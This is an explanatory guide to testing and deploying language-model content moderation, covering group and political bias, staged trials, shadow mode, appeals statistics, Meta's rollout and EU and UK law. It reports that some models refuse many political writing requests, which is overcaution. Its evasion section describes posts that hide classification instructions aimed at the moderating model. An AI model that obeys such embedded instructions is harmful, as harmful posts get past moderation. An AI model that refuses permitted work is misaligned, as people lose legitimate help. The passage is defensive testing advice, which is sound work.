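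For the repetition test, running each post five times will catch much of the instability, but not all of it. If the model has a 20% chance of flagging a post, there is a 33% chance that all five verdicts will be the same. The team should use the same settings as in production and report the share of posts whose verdict changed, separately for harmful and harmless posts.

### Group and political bias

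Wang and Song isolated group bias by changing only the group named in a sentence. They filled in 421 sentence templates from HateCheck for each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones) above 0.95. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often.

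Hy4 passed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant. The same definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 then missed more hatred of immigrants. A policy team should therefore test its list of protected groups as well as the model.

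A difference in error rates between groups can come from the test sentences rather than from bias in the model. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors behind the 10.4% were on reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. On identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. All the models came from Chinese developers and judged artificial English sentences, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other models or real posts. A platform can still apply the method to its own policy in an afternoon.

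Tests for political bias must distinguish what a model refuses to write from how it classifies other people's posts. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured refusals to write by asking ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. It repeated each request five times and counted evasive answers as refusals. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places where people can freely criticise the authorities, such as Japan and Chile, and 34% of those about places that punish criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

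This doesn't show that the same models would remove a user's post criticising the Thai king. Writing a flyer is a different task from applying a written rule to an existing flyer, and a moderation prompt can state that political criticism is allowed. The two tasks may still be connected. Rogers and Zhang (2025) ask how a model's built-in safeguards affect its labels. In an earlier study, they saw a "bias towards neutrality" when GPT-3.5 classified Chinese posts about the war in Ukraine.

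In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told six models to adopt strongly political personas and judge whether text and memes were hateful. The personas barely changed overall accuracy, but they did change which posts the models flagged. On political content, the models tended to favour the persona's side. Few platforms would give a moderator a political persona, so the study shows how much a prompt can shift a model's judgements, but not which way the model leans without a persona.

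To test the deployed system, a team can write the same criticism of several parties and governments and compare which versions the system flags. The team should count refusals separately, because a refusal to process a post about one government may delay that post even if the model never flags it as harmful. If a bias comes from the base model, rewording the prompt may not remove it, and other platforms that use the model may share it, according to ECNL's report.

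### Deliberate evasion

The test must include attempts at evasion in users' posts as well as in chatbot prompts. It should cover altered spelling, coded words and emojis, and violations moved into a part of the post that the system may not check. It should also cover instructions for classifying the post that are hidden in its text, speech or images. The model should treat these instructions as part of the material it is classifying.

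The team needs to test the plain version of every disguised post, because evasion has worked only if the model catches the plain version and misses the disguised one. Hy4 tended to miss hateful sentences about women in both normal and altered spelling, so correcting the spelling wouldn't have helped. For hidden instructions, the team compares the model's decisions on the same post with and without the instruction. The test also needs harmless posts, such as a security lesson that quotes such an instruction, because a model that flags every suspicious phrase will also flag posts that discuss the problem.

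The average success rate of evasion methods understates the danger. If one of 50 methods always gets past the model and the rest always fail, the average is only 2%, but drug sellers can all copy the working method within days. The team should treat any method that works reliably as a failure to fix before launch, restrict access to the examples, and test again with new ones after the fix.

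## Running the model inside the organisation before it acts on users

So far the team has chosen and prepared every post the model judged. Next, the team runs the model on the organisation's own traffic, in stages, to find most mistakes before a user loses a post.

### Why other people's results don't settle the question

A customer has reason to repeat tests that others have already run. A published score measures how one model, set up in one way, applied one policy to one collection of posts, and a customer changes nearly all of those conditions.

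The first difference is the policy. In 2024, Boicel noted that OpenAI described its moderation categories too briefly for companies to tell whether the categories matched their own rules. A model that takes the customer's policy in its prompt avoids this problem, but nobody else has tested it with that policy.

The best model can depend on the content being moderated. *VLM as Policy* (2025), a paper from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, tested several models on 1,000 of the platform's videos. GPT-4o was right on 76.2% of them, while a far smaller classifier trained on Kuaishou's own videos was right on 78.5%.

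The safety filters around a model can also stop it from answering. *UNIVID* reports that in ByteDance's test of video descriptions, the safety guardrails of commercial models left 12.9% of cases without a description. In the audit of TikTok's feed, Google's filter refused only 1.1% of videos. Two thirds of ByteDance's test videos broke its rules, which probably explains much of the difference. Another platform can't infer its own refusal rate from either figure.

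The model's value also depends on the people who work with it. A model that outperforms hurried reviewers may add nothing for experienced ones. A wrongful removal does less damage if the appeals team reverses it in an hour than if it stands for a month.

An organisation can correct an outside score for some of these differences, for example by putting its own prevalence into the formula for precision. But the formula also needs the false positive rate on the organisation's own harmless posts, which it can learn only by testing the model on them. In a trial before release, the model's verdicts are only logged, so the team can change the prompt or the threshold before wrong verdicts lead to deleted posts or banned accounts.

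This argument is weaker when mistakes do little harm. A forum that only wants the model to sort its review queue can learn most of what it needs to know by watching the queue for a few weeks.

### Four stages

Engineers in other fields already test in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers software that learns to control networks and other systems, recommends offline tests, then replay, shadow mode and a limited release. Full release comes only after the operator has tested the monitoring and the way back to the old system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that limited releases need stopping criteria fixed in advance. For moderation, the stages could look like this:

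| Stage | Entry condition | Measurements | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past content | The frozen system met its pass marks on the test set | Flags per day in each category; accuracy on a freshly labelled sample | A category misses its mark, or wrongful flags triple during a past news event |
| Shadow mode | The replay raised no unsolved problem, and moderators can't see the verdicts | Precision, recall, response time, posts without a verdict | Precision is clearly below the minimum, or over 1% of posts get no verdict |
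| Advice to reviewers | Shadow-mode results met the marks for advice | Reviewers' accuracy and speed, with and without advice | Reviewers make more mistakes with advice than without it |
| Automatic action in one category and language | Results for that category and language met the marks for removal, and the team has practised switching the model off | Random human checks of removed and untouched posts; appeals; time to restore a post | 20 or more of the day's 200 checked removals are wrong |

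The numbers in the stop rules are examples. An organisation should set its own before each stage begins, because people who have spent months on a launch will be reluctant to halt it.

### Replay of past content

In a replay, the team runs the frozen system on several months of old posts in the order they appeared. A test set gives one score per category, but a replay also shows how the number of flags changes from day to day, including in the week of a terrorist attack, when many users quote violent language to report or condemn it.

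Replays are an easy way to compare versions of a system. ByteDance simulated its moderation model with and without a library of about 100,000 past violations to consult. With the library, recall on violations that moderation had previously missed rose from 51.1% to 53.6%, but precision fell from 85.4% to 78.3%. The model acted on 1.48% of videos with the library and 1.34% without it. These figures imply that the library added about 145 correct actions and 1,250 wrong ones per million videos. *UNIVID* presents the library as an option for when recall matters most, but nearly nine extra wrong actions for each extra correct one would be justified only if the violations caused serious harm.

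When replaying past decisions, the team must give the model only what was available when each decision was due. Kuaishou's model, for example, uses the 20 most popular comments under a video as evidence, but a new upload has no comments. A replay that included comments would overstate how well the model could check videos before publication.

Past decisions also make poor labels, especially if engineers trained the model on them, as Meta did, according to The Decoder. People therefore need to label a fresh sample of the old posts.

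### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the model judges live posts as they arrive. The team records its decisions without acting on them, while the existing moderation system runs as usual. This lets the team find problems that don't appear in the archive, such as very recent slang, captions that fail to reach the model, and delays at busy hours.

Kuaishou's figures show why the system needs testing under load. Its 48 graphics processors handle 6.81 videos a second, or about 588,000 a day, but average traffic is 600,000 videos a day. If 6.81 videos a second is the maximum, the system can't keep up even with average traffic.

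Suppose a model in shadow mode judges 1,000,000 posts and flags 30,000. The million must include posts that the present system removed, or the estimates will leave out the harm it already catches. Reviewers then label a random sample of the flagged posts and another of the unflagged ones:

| | Posts | Sampled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30,000 | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 16,500 |
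| Not flagged | 970,000 | 5,000 | 45 (0.9%) | 8,730 |

Precision is 55%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 58%. Recall is

16,500 / (16,500 + 8,730) ≈ 65%.

The recall estimate is less certain because each harmful post in the unflagged sample represents 194 others. Finding 45 harmful posts in 5,000 is consistent with a true rate from 0.67% to 1.20%, or about 6,500 to 11,700 missed posts, so recall could be from 59% to 72%. Including the uncertainty about the flagged posts widens this range by less than half a percentage point. To narrow it to about 62% to 69%, reviewers would have to label 20,000 unflagged posts instead of 5,000.

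Under the sample pass marks for removing drug sales, this model would pass on precision and fail on recall.

Labelling mistakes could change that result. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless posts as harmful, about 25 of the 45 apparent misses are actually harmless, and true recall is about 81%. Rechecking all 45 takes less than an hour. As with the test set, reviewers should also recheck a few hundred randomly chosen posts that were labelled harmless.

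The same labels can be used to measure the present system's recall. Suppose it caught 200 of the 550 harmful posts in the flagged sample and 5 of the 45 in the other sample. Weighted in the same way, these represent 6,000 + 970, or about 7,000, harmful posts caught, which is a recall of 28%.

Shadow mode needs an exception for emergencies. If the model flags a credible threat to someone's life, a reviewer should see the post at once. This doesn't distort the measurement because the system has already stored the model's verdict. After recording their labels, reviewers should also report any harmful posts they find in the samples.

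### Hours, cost and delay

If two people each spend a minute labelling each of the 6,000 sampled posts, the work takes 200 hours. Settling disputes on 5% of the posts, at three minutes each, adds 15 hours. Human review in the Zefr study cost about 65 cents per video, so double labelling at that rate would cost about $7,800.

Running the model on a million posts would cost another $10,000 at one cent each, the price of Gemini in the Bluesky study. But the team can estimate accuracy from a random 100,000 posts, which would cost $1,000 and produce about 3,000 flags, more than enough for the sample. The team could then run the model on full traffic for a day or two to test whether it can handle the load.

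Five reviewers each labelling for 20 hours a week would finish in just over two weeks. Using only experts would take much longer. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper by Meta researchers, reports that expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. At 300 a week, 6,000 posts would take 20 weeks, and each round of corrections would add several more. A team can save time by having ordinary moderators label the samples and sending only the 300 or so disputes to experts.

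Another model could do some of the labelling. Pinterest uses multimodal models to label its daily samples, which Dobi and colleagues say is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Before Pinterest relies on such a model for a new policy, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. In a trial, the labelling model should differ from the model being tested, since any mistakes they share would count as correct answers.

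### Advice to reviewers

At the next stage, reviewers see the model's verdicts and still make every decision. The main purpose, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), is to make human judgments faster, more accurate and more consistent. The model can also point to the relevant policy clause, so the reviewer doesn't have to search a long rulebook.

Shadow mode can't show whether the model's advice helps reviewers, because they never see it. The team can now repeat the earlier comparison of assisted and unassisted reviewers on live posts, showing the advice for a random half of the posts.

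Suppose reviewers are right on 90% of 1,000 posts without advice and on 93% of another 1,000 with it. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the advice probably improves accuracy. It may not save much time, though. Structured explanations cut professional moderators' decision time by 7.4% in the experiment described earlier. The same reduction here would mean reviewing all 30,000 flagged posts in 463 hours instead of 500. Larger savings require letting the model decide some cases alone.

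### Automatic action in one category and language

The model now acts without a reviewer, but only on one kind of content, such as insults in English. The team can see for the first time how users respond. People who want to insult others will try new spellings, and people whose harmless posts the model removes will either appeal or give up.

Successful appeals undercount mistakes because many people give up without appealing. If one in ten users appeals a wrongful removal, 50 successful appeals correspond to 500 wrongful removals. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone has appealed.

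Suppose reviewers check 200 of the posts the model flags each day, and the organisation stops the model if 20 or more of those flags are wrong. With a true precision of 95%, this would happen by chance about once a year. If precision fell to 85%, the rule would stop the model on about 98% of days. The checks take one reviewer a little over three hours a day. Reviewers also need to sample posts that the model left up, or nobody will notice a fall in recall.

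An organisation can stop the model only if people can take over its work. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size. A company that had cut its teams this much would struggle to return to human review, even if its stop rule required it. An organisation should keep its reviewers at least until the trial is over, and count their pay as part of the trial's cost.

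### What platforms have published about their trials

TikTok's filter-and-refine system, in which a cheap filter chooses the videos that a multimodal model will judge, has both offline and live results:

| | Offline test | Live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 50,000 videos that the filter had passed on | Live traffic, 12 kinds of violation |
| Accuracy | F1 of 61%, against 37% for an older classifier | Precision up 19% |
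| Automatic actions | Not measured | Up 41% on average, and 22% to 66% depending on the violation |
| Computing | About 20 hours of training on eight processors | 1.5% of the cost of running the large model on every video |

Wang and colleagues don't give the starting precision, so it's unclear whether the number of wrongful actions rose or fell. Suppose the 19% is a relative gain. If precision started at 50%, every 100 old actions included 50 wrong ones, and the 141 that replaced them would include 57. If it started at 80%, wrong actions would fall from 20 to 7. The number would stay the same if precision started at about 60%.

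The live trial didn't measure recall. To measure it, a shadow test of such a system should include a sample of the 97.5% of videos that the filter drops. The cost figure is also hard to explain, since judging 2.5% of videos should take roughly 2.5% of the computing needed to judge them all.

In a simulation, ByteDance's newer system cut the share of views that went to violating videos from 0.255% to 0.146%, and the rate of wrongful enforcement from 35.4% to 22.3%. The body of *UNIVID* explains that these results are simulated, but the abstract presents them as reductions the system achieves. ByteDance also gives live results for one component, the filter. After launch, it flagged 11.5% more videos and its precision rose from 35.9% to 75.6%, so correct flags more than doubled and wrong ones fell by 58%.

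Kuaishou compared users whose feeds its model moderated with users whose feeds it didn't. User reports fell by 24% in one of its apps and 19% in another, while the number of daily users barely changed. But the model judged only videos that users had already reported more than five times, and the platform stopped promoting those the model found in violation. Reports would have fallen even if the model had picked some of those videos at random. *VLM as Policy* doesn't report how many harmless videos lost their promotion in the live test.

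*Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares a new model offline with the one Tencent was using. On Tencent's video platform, the share of content that the model was confident enough to decide without a person was 15.3% higher with the new model. This share indicates how much labour the model could save, but an overconfident model would also score well.

### The objections to testing in-house

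During testing, harmful posts that the model would catch stay online. In the shadow-mode example, the present system catches about 7,000 harmful posts and the model would catch 16,500. If the million posts are a month's traffic, each month of delay leaves about 9,500 more harmful posts online. The delay also spares up to 13,500 harmless posts a month from removal.

The delay does more harm than good if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, as in the earlier example for drug sales, but it prevents far more harm than it causes if the ratio is reversed, as for insults. The organisation can't tell which case applies until it has some results. It can reduce the harm from waiting by letting the model rank the review queue as soon as the first results look good.

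Delay also means that moderators keep looking at disturbing material. The test adds little, since the samples contain 595 harmful posts, each seen by two people, but the moderators' ordinary work during a long trial could expose them to thousands. That is a good reason to test graphic violence first, even if another category would save more money.

Small organisations have few people to spare, but they also have fewer posts. A forum might get 20,000 posts a month, of which the model flags 600, with the same error rates as in the example. One moderator could check every flagged post and 1,000 of the others in about 27 hours. The forum would then know the month's precision, apart from labelling mistakes, and that recall was between 50% and 78%. That range is too wide to justify automatic removal, but it is good enough to decide whether the model should sort the queue.

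Forums with similar rules could also build a shared, private test set and try each new model on it once. This would divide the labelling work and screen out poor models, but each forum would still need a small sample of its own traffic.

The hardest objection to answer is that the organisation marks its own work. The engineers want to launch the system they built, and the managers want the savings. An organisation can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the labelling to a team that doesn't report to either. Pinterest keeps its measurements separate from enforcement by never using its enforcement models' scores as labels. Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of the results, as they do with Meta.

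### Meta's procedure and outside audits

Meta describes a procedure similar to the stages above. Besides comparing a model with its most experienced reviewers, Meta says it tests the model in several phases before the model takes over enforcement. The model must consistently do better than the existing systems in every phase, and Meta keeps tracking its accuracy afterwards.

Meta doesn't give pass marks, sample sizes or results by language. It also doesn't say how long a model must do better to count as doing so "consistently", or whether it uses shadow mode.

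Harrison Dupré reports that in November Meta gave the Guardian the same two figures as in June, 13% fewer mistakes than people and 10% more violations found, and said they came from its "latest tests". Given the reported switch from Gemini to Muse Spark, it's unclear which model the figures apply to.

The pace of the rollout is also in doubt. In a March post quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams*, Meta planned a rollout over "the next few years", but language models had reportedly taken over about half of its human review requests by June. The two statements may refer to different systems. According to The Decoder, one insider said there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout and that the models still removed harmless posts. Employees who spoke to the Guardian said the models had particular trouble with languages other than English.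 None of them gave error rates, and Meta's averages could be accurate even if the models do badly in less widely used languages.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company measures precision by labelling samples of posts it has acted on, sometimes with two labellers and a third to break ties, and reports a 95% range. In the shadow-mode example, this method would use only the 1,000 flagged posts. It would correctly estimate precision at 52% to 58%, but it would not detect the 8,730 harmful posts that the model missed.

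Outside auditors could check such claims. Aswad and colleagues called for independent oversight and regular audits based on actual performance, and urged Meta to publish the results of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). The Oversight Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, but its access to Meta's system is confidential, so the public may never see the figures behind that guidance.

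An auditor should choose the posts to check, because a company could leave out the hard ones. With access to the stored shadow-mode verdicts, the auditor could draw 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged posts at random. Two outside labellers could judge them all in about 43 hours of combined work. The sample would give only a rough estimate of recall, but the auditor could easily use it to detect a false claim of 90% precision if the true figure was 55%.

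## Widening the release and checking the results

If the model has removed insults in English for a few months without triggering its stop rule, the organisation can extend it to more categories, more languages or harsher penalties. The organisation should make only one of these changes at a time. If it adds Spanish and account suspensions in the same week and complaints double, nobody can tell which change caused the increase.

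The easiest categories to add have clear rules and plenty of test posts, and reviewers can quickly undo mistakes in them. Each addition still needs its own pass marks and period in shadow mode. The organisation should add a language only once it has reviewers who speak it, because without them nobody can audit the model or decide appeals.

Harsher penalties should come last, but a platform with few penalties has to jump from mild to severe. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent ban, found that Instagram stops repeat offenders from broadcasting live and then disables their accounts, with no temporary suspension in between. The live restriction has no effect on many users, since only those with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live and many of them never do. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period.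 A model that is too unreliable to ban users might still be accurate enough to make their accounts read-only for a week.

Within each extension, the platform can assign accounts to the model at random, starting with 5%. If the model would remove 30,000 posts a month at full scale with a precision of 95%, it will wrongly remove about 75 posts in the first month instead of 1,500. The platform should also leave a random 5% of accounts under the old system for as long as it can. Comparing the two groups shows the model's effect, since the same news and policy affect both. Moderating the second group also keeps human reviewers in practice. Some users will get the worse system, so for threats to life the platform should moderate both groups with whatever catches the most.

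### Changes that need a new test

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final test on unused posts, then shadow mode beside the current version |
| Prompt, threshold or number of frames | The final test, with a count of the verdicts that change |
| Policy | Relabelling of the affected posts, then the final test |
| New country or language | A new sample, labelled by people who know the place, with separate pass marks |
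| New penalty | The check against that penalty's own pass mark, including how fast appeals correct mistakes |
| Crisis or election | Daily audits of posts about the event, with more decisions going to people |

A new model version can make moderation worse for some users even if its average score stays the same. Suppose two versions are each right on 95% of 2,000 test posts, but each is right on 60 posts that the other gets wrong. Switching versions corrects 60 verdicts and introduces 60 new errors. If 40 of the new errors are on Portuguese posts, and fewer of the corrections are, moderation gets worse for Portuguese speakers.

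The system can change without the team deciding to change it, for example when a provider updates a filter or a software fault cuts captions off. The team can catch many of these changes by running the same 1,000 posts through the system every night. Since the posts don't change, a jump in the number of changed verdicts must come from the system. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period". If false positives double for three days, the total for the quarter rises by only about 3%, so a quarterly figure would barely show the fault.

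A crisis changes what people post, even if the moderation system stays the same. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and attributes the rise to real-world events. Witnesses and journalists post footage of the same events, so error rates measured in a quiet month may no longer hold.

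Mistaken restrictions need to be corrected quickly during an election. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that during Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. In the same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action. Meta attributed the suspension to its network security systems, so the case is weak evidence about its moderation models, but a review within two hours could still have come too late. For accounts like these, a person should approve the restriction before it takes effect.

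### Keeping a way back

The organisation can switch the model off only if it has the old software in working order, a current policy that people can apply without the model, and enough trained reviewers.

Reviewing 30,000 flagged posts a month takes about 500 hours. A reviewer who spends 120 hours a month on posts can handle 7,200, so the work takes a little over four people. If the organisation has kept only one reviewer and new ones take two months to train, about 45,600 posts will be waiting when they start. An organisation that can't afford to keep four reviewers idle can give them audits, appeals and the accounts left under the old system, then move them back to the queue in an emergency.

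The team also has to undo what a faulty version has already done. It should record the model version, prompt and threshold behind every removal, so that it can find everything a bad update removed and restore the harmless posts without waiting for authors to appeal. The team should practise the whole switch at least once before extending the model further.

### Random audits after launch

The random checks of removed and untouched posts should continue after the trial and cover every language in which the model acts. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, an error rate that a worldwide average could easily hide.

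Falling recall is the hardest change to notice. In the earlier shadow-mode example, 0.9% of unflagged posts were harmful and recall was 65%. If that share rose to 1.35% while the total amount of harm stayed the same, recall would drop to about 48%. Comparing samples of 5,000 unflagged posts from before and after the drop, each taken over a month, would still have only slightly better than an even chance of showing a significant difference. The team can improve the odds by sampling risky posts more heavily and weighting the results, as in the original test set, or by pooling several months.

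### Appeals, reversals and time to correction

Appeals cost little to count, and many companies treat the share they reverse as an error rate. In this invented example, a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are wrong. The true error rate is 10% in every row:

| | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Removals reversed | Share of appeals reversed | Share of all removals reversed |
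|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing is difficult; people decide | 100 | 180 | 89 | 32% | 0.9% |
| Appealing takes one click; people decide | 400 | 1,800 | 410 | 19% | 4.1% |
| Appealing is difficult; the same model decides | 100 | 180 | 22 | 8% | 0.2% |

In the first two rows, reviewers restore 80% of the appealed posts that are harmless and mistakenly restore 5% of those that are harmful. In the third, the model repeats most of its own errors and restores only 20% of the harmless posts and 1% of the harmful ones. The platform with the fewest reversals therefore has the worst appeals process and the same error rate. Checking a random sample of 500 removals would give a much closer estimate of the error rate. If 50 are wrong, the estimate is 10%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points.

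Appeal figures omit some wrongful decisions because users can't appeal every decision. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, people can appeal its decisions "unless there are extreme safety concerns". TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes a user whose case Meta's AI closed without letting her appeal.

Appeals by authors also don't reveal harmful posts that stay up. In the Oversight Board case, an Instagram account had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she knew there. A platform should therefore audit a sample of rejected user reports as well as rejected appeals.

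Appeals are still useful for finding the cause of a mistake. The Verge reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed against the automatic removal of one cartoon from Meta's platforms and 98% of them had won, but Meta kept the cartoon in its database of banned images until the Oversight Board took up the case. After a handful of reversals for the same image or phrase, a platform should pause further removals until someone has checked the rule or database entry that caused them.

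Time to correction should be measured from removal to restoration, and it should include cases that are still open. Suppose a platform wrongly bans 100 people, restores 80 after a day, and has kept the other 20 locked out for 60 days so far. The average is one day for the closed cases, but already almost 13 days for all 100.

### Meta after the rollout

Meta's rollout has produced two kinds of evidence, complaints from users and employees and averages from the company. They seem to contradict each other.

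*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells New York Times reporting from July 2026 on people who had wrongly lost their accounts. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff, but made no progress until the Times intervened. More than 60,000 users signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

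Many of the more than 750 public comments in the Oversight Board's case contained similar complaints. People wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it, that they had received no explanation, or that they had found no way to appeal.

A Meta spokesman responded to the Times by citing the company's June figures of 13% fewer mistakes than people and 10% more violations found. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If that is true, the bans are evidence against Meta's appeals process, which failed to correct them, but not against the new models.

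The employees who spoke to the Guardian in November also said that the new systems missed nuance and removed posts they shouldn't have. Harrison Dupré quotes one who called the situation "really a mess" and found that some teams they tried to contact no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case, even for people who knew someone at Meta. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. The totals depend on how many people report to the group, and they don't separate takedowns by the new models from those by older tools.

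Meta repeated its 13% and 10% figures to the Guardian and said that users could appeal.

### How both sides could be right

A model can make fewer mistakes than human moderators overall and still leave some users worse off. Suppose human moderators get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while the model gets 8% wrong in English and 15% wrong in other languages. If English accounts for 90% of decisions, the model's overall error rate is 8.7%. That is 13% fewer mistakes than the moderators make, but users who post in other languages face 50% more.

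A model with a 13% lower error rate than human moderators still makes more mistakes in total once it makes about 15% more decisions than they did. Each mistake can also last longer. If 100 wrongful bans used to last two days each and 87 now last five days each, users lose 435 days of access instead of 200.

Even a 13% improvement would leave many people with a real grievance. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. That is more than 570,000 posts and other items a day. Reducing the total by 13% would leave about 46 million mistakes a quarter.

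### What Meta's enforcement reports show

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of removals that were wrong therefore fell from nearly 13% to around 8% on Instagram but hardly changed on Facebook.

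The gain on Instagram is too large to come only from replacing people with models that make 13% fewer mistakes. That change alone would have lowered the figure only to about 11%. The models may also have replaced older software that did worse than people, or Meta may have changed what it removes. The reported precision combines every kind of removal, so it doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

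The best published evidence for the models is that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. Prevalence measures the harm that remained on the platform, which a test score does not. But Meta had announced in March that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If the measuring model and the enforcing model miss the same pictures, those pictures stay online and are left out of the prevalence figure.

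Several other things changed between 2025 and late 2026:

| Change | How it could affect the comparison |
|---|---|
| Looser enforcement from January 2025 | Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) already put US mistakes more than 75% lower, before the new models took over |
| New reviewer training in late 2025 | Reviewers labelled samples differently, so measured prevalence rose in some categories even if the content stayed the same |
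| Job cuts in May 2026 | Fewer people could correct mistakes, so complaints could rise even if mistakes fell |
| Switch from Google's Gemini to Muse Spark | The same 13% and 10% may describe different models |

The job cuts affected 8,000 people, including members of the teams that handle harmful content, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The cuts make the employees' account of slow corrections more plausible, but the remaining employees can't estimate an error rate from the failures they see.

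Meta could settle most of the dispute with data it already holds or could collect in a few weeks. It could send a random share of review requests to people and the rest to the model, under the same policy, then have outside labellers judge samples from both groups without knowing whether a person or the model had decided. The results would need to include missed violations and a breakdown by language. For account bans, Meta should publish the share of wrongful bans in a random sample, separately for the new models and the older tools, and how long each wrongly banned user waited to get the account back. If the model made fewer mistakes in every large language group and users recovered their accounts as quickly as before, the employees' worries would apply to isolated cases, whereas gains only in English would mean that both sides had been right.

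### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from small companies, to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, the report must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, along with its purposes and safeguards. It must also state how many complaints users made, the median time the service took to decide them and how many decisions it reversed. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

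These reports could expose a model that works in German and fails in Maltese, but the Act doesn't specify how to calculate the error rate. A company could report the share of automated removals that it later reversed. In the first row of the appeals table, that share is 0.9%, while the true error rate is 10%. Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. Article 37 also requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. An auditor can check how the company calculated its figures, but a compliance audit doesn't necessarily include fresh labels for a random sample of posts.

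Article 20 requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not only by automated means. The Hansons live in Portugal, so this rule protects them. If software alone rejected their appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, Meta broke the rule. The rule makes reversals somewhat more informative, since a person can catch an error that the model would repeat. But it sets no standard for how closely the person must look, and a reviewer who approves the model's answer after two seconds adds little.

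Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has no equivalent of the EU's rule on human involvement in complaints. Section 21 does require a complaints procedure that is easy to use and open to people whose posts or accounts a service has restricted over illegal content. Users can also complain if a service uses detection technology in ways its terms don't allow, and section 10 requires those terms to explain how the technology works. Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content recommends that large or high-risk services set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. Each service chooses its own targets, so it can meet them and still have a poor model. Ofcom can also require the biggest services to publish transparency reports, but their content depends on what Ofcom asks for.

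### The Oversight Board and EFF

The Oversight Board opened its inquiry into moderation by language models on 1 October 2026. It asked the public how these systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how well they handle small languages, images, audio and video. It also asked how companies should explain automated decisions to users. The Board's report will draw on its confidential access to Meta's system and should help other companies design tests. The report will support Meta's accuracy claims only if it includes error rates and sample sizes, which the Board did not promise in its announcement.

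In its account-ban decision, the Board had already asked platforms to tell users what part automation played in a ban, let them explain appeals in writing, and publish detailed figures on disabled accounts. Those figures would show whether bans are rising and in which categories, but platforms would also need a random audit to learn how many bans are wrong.

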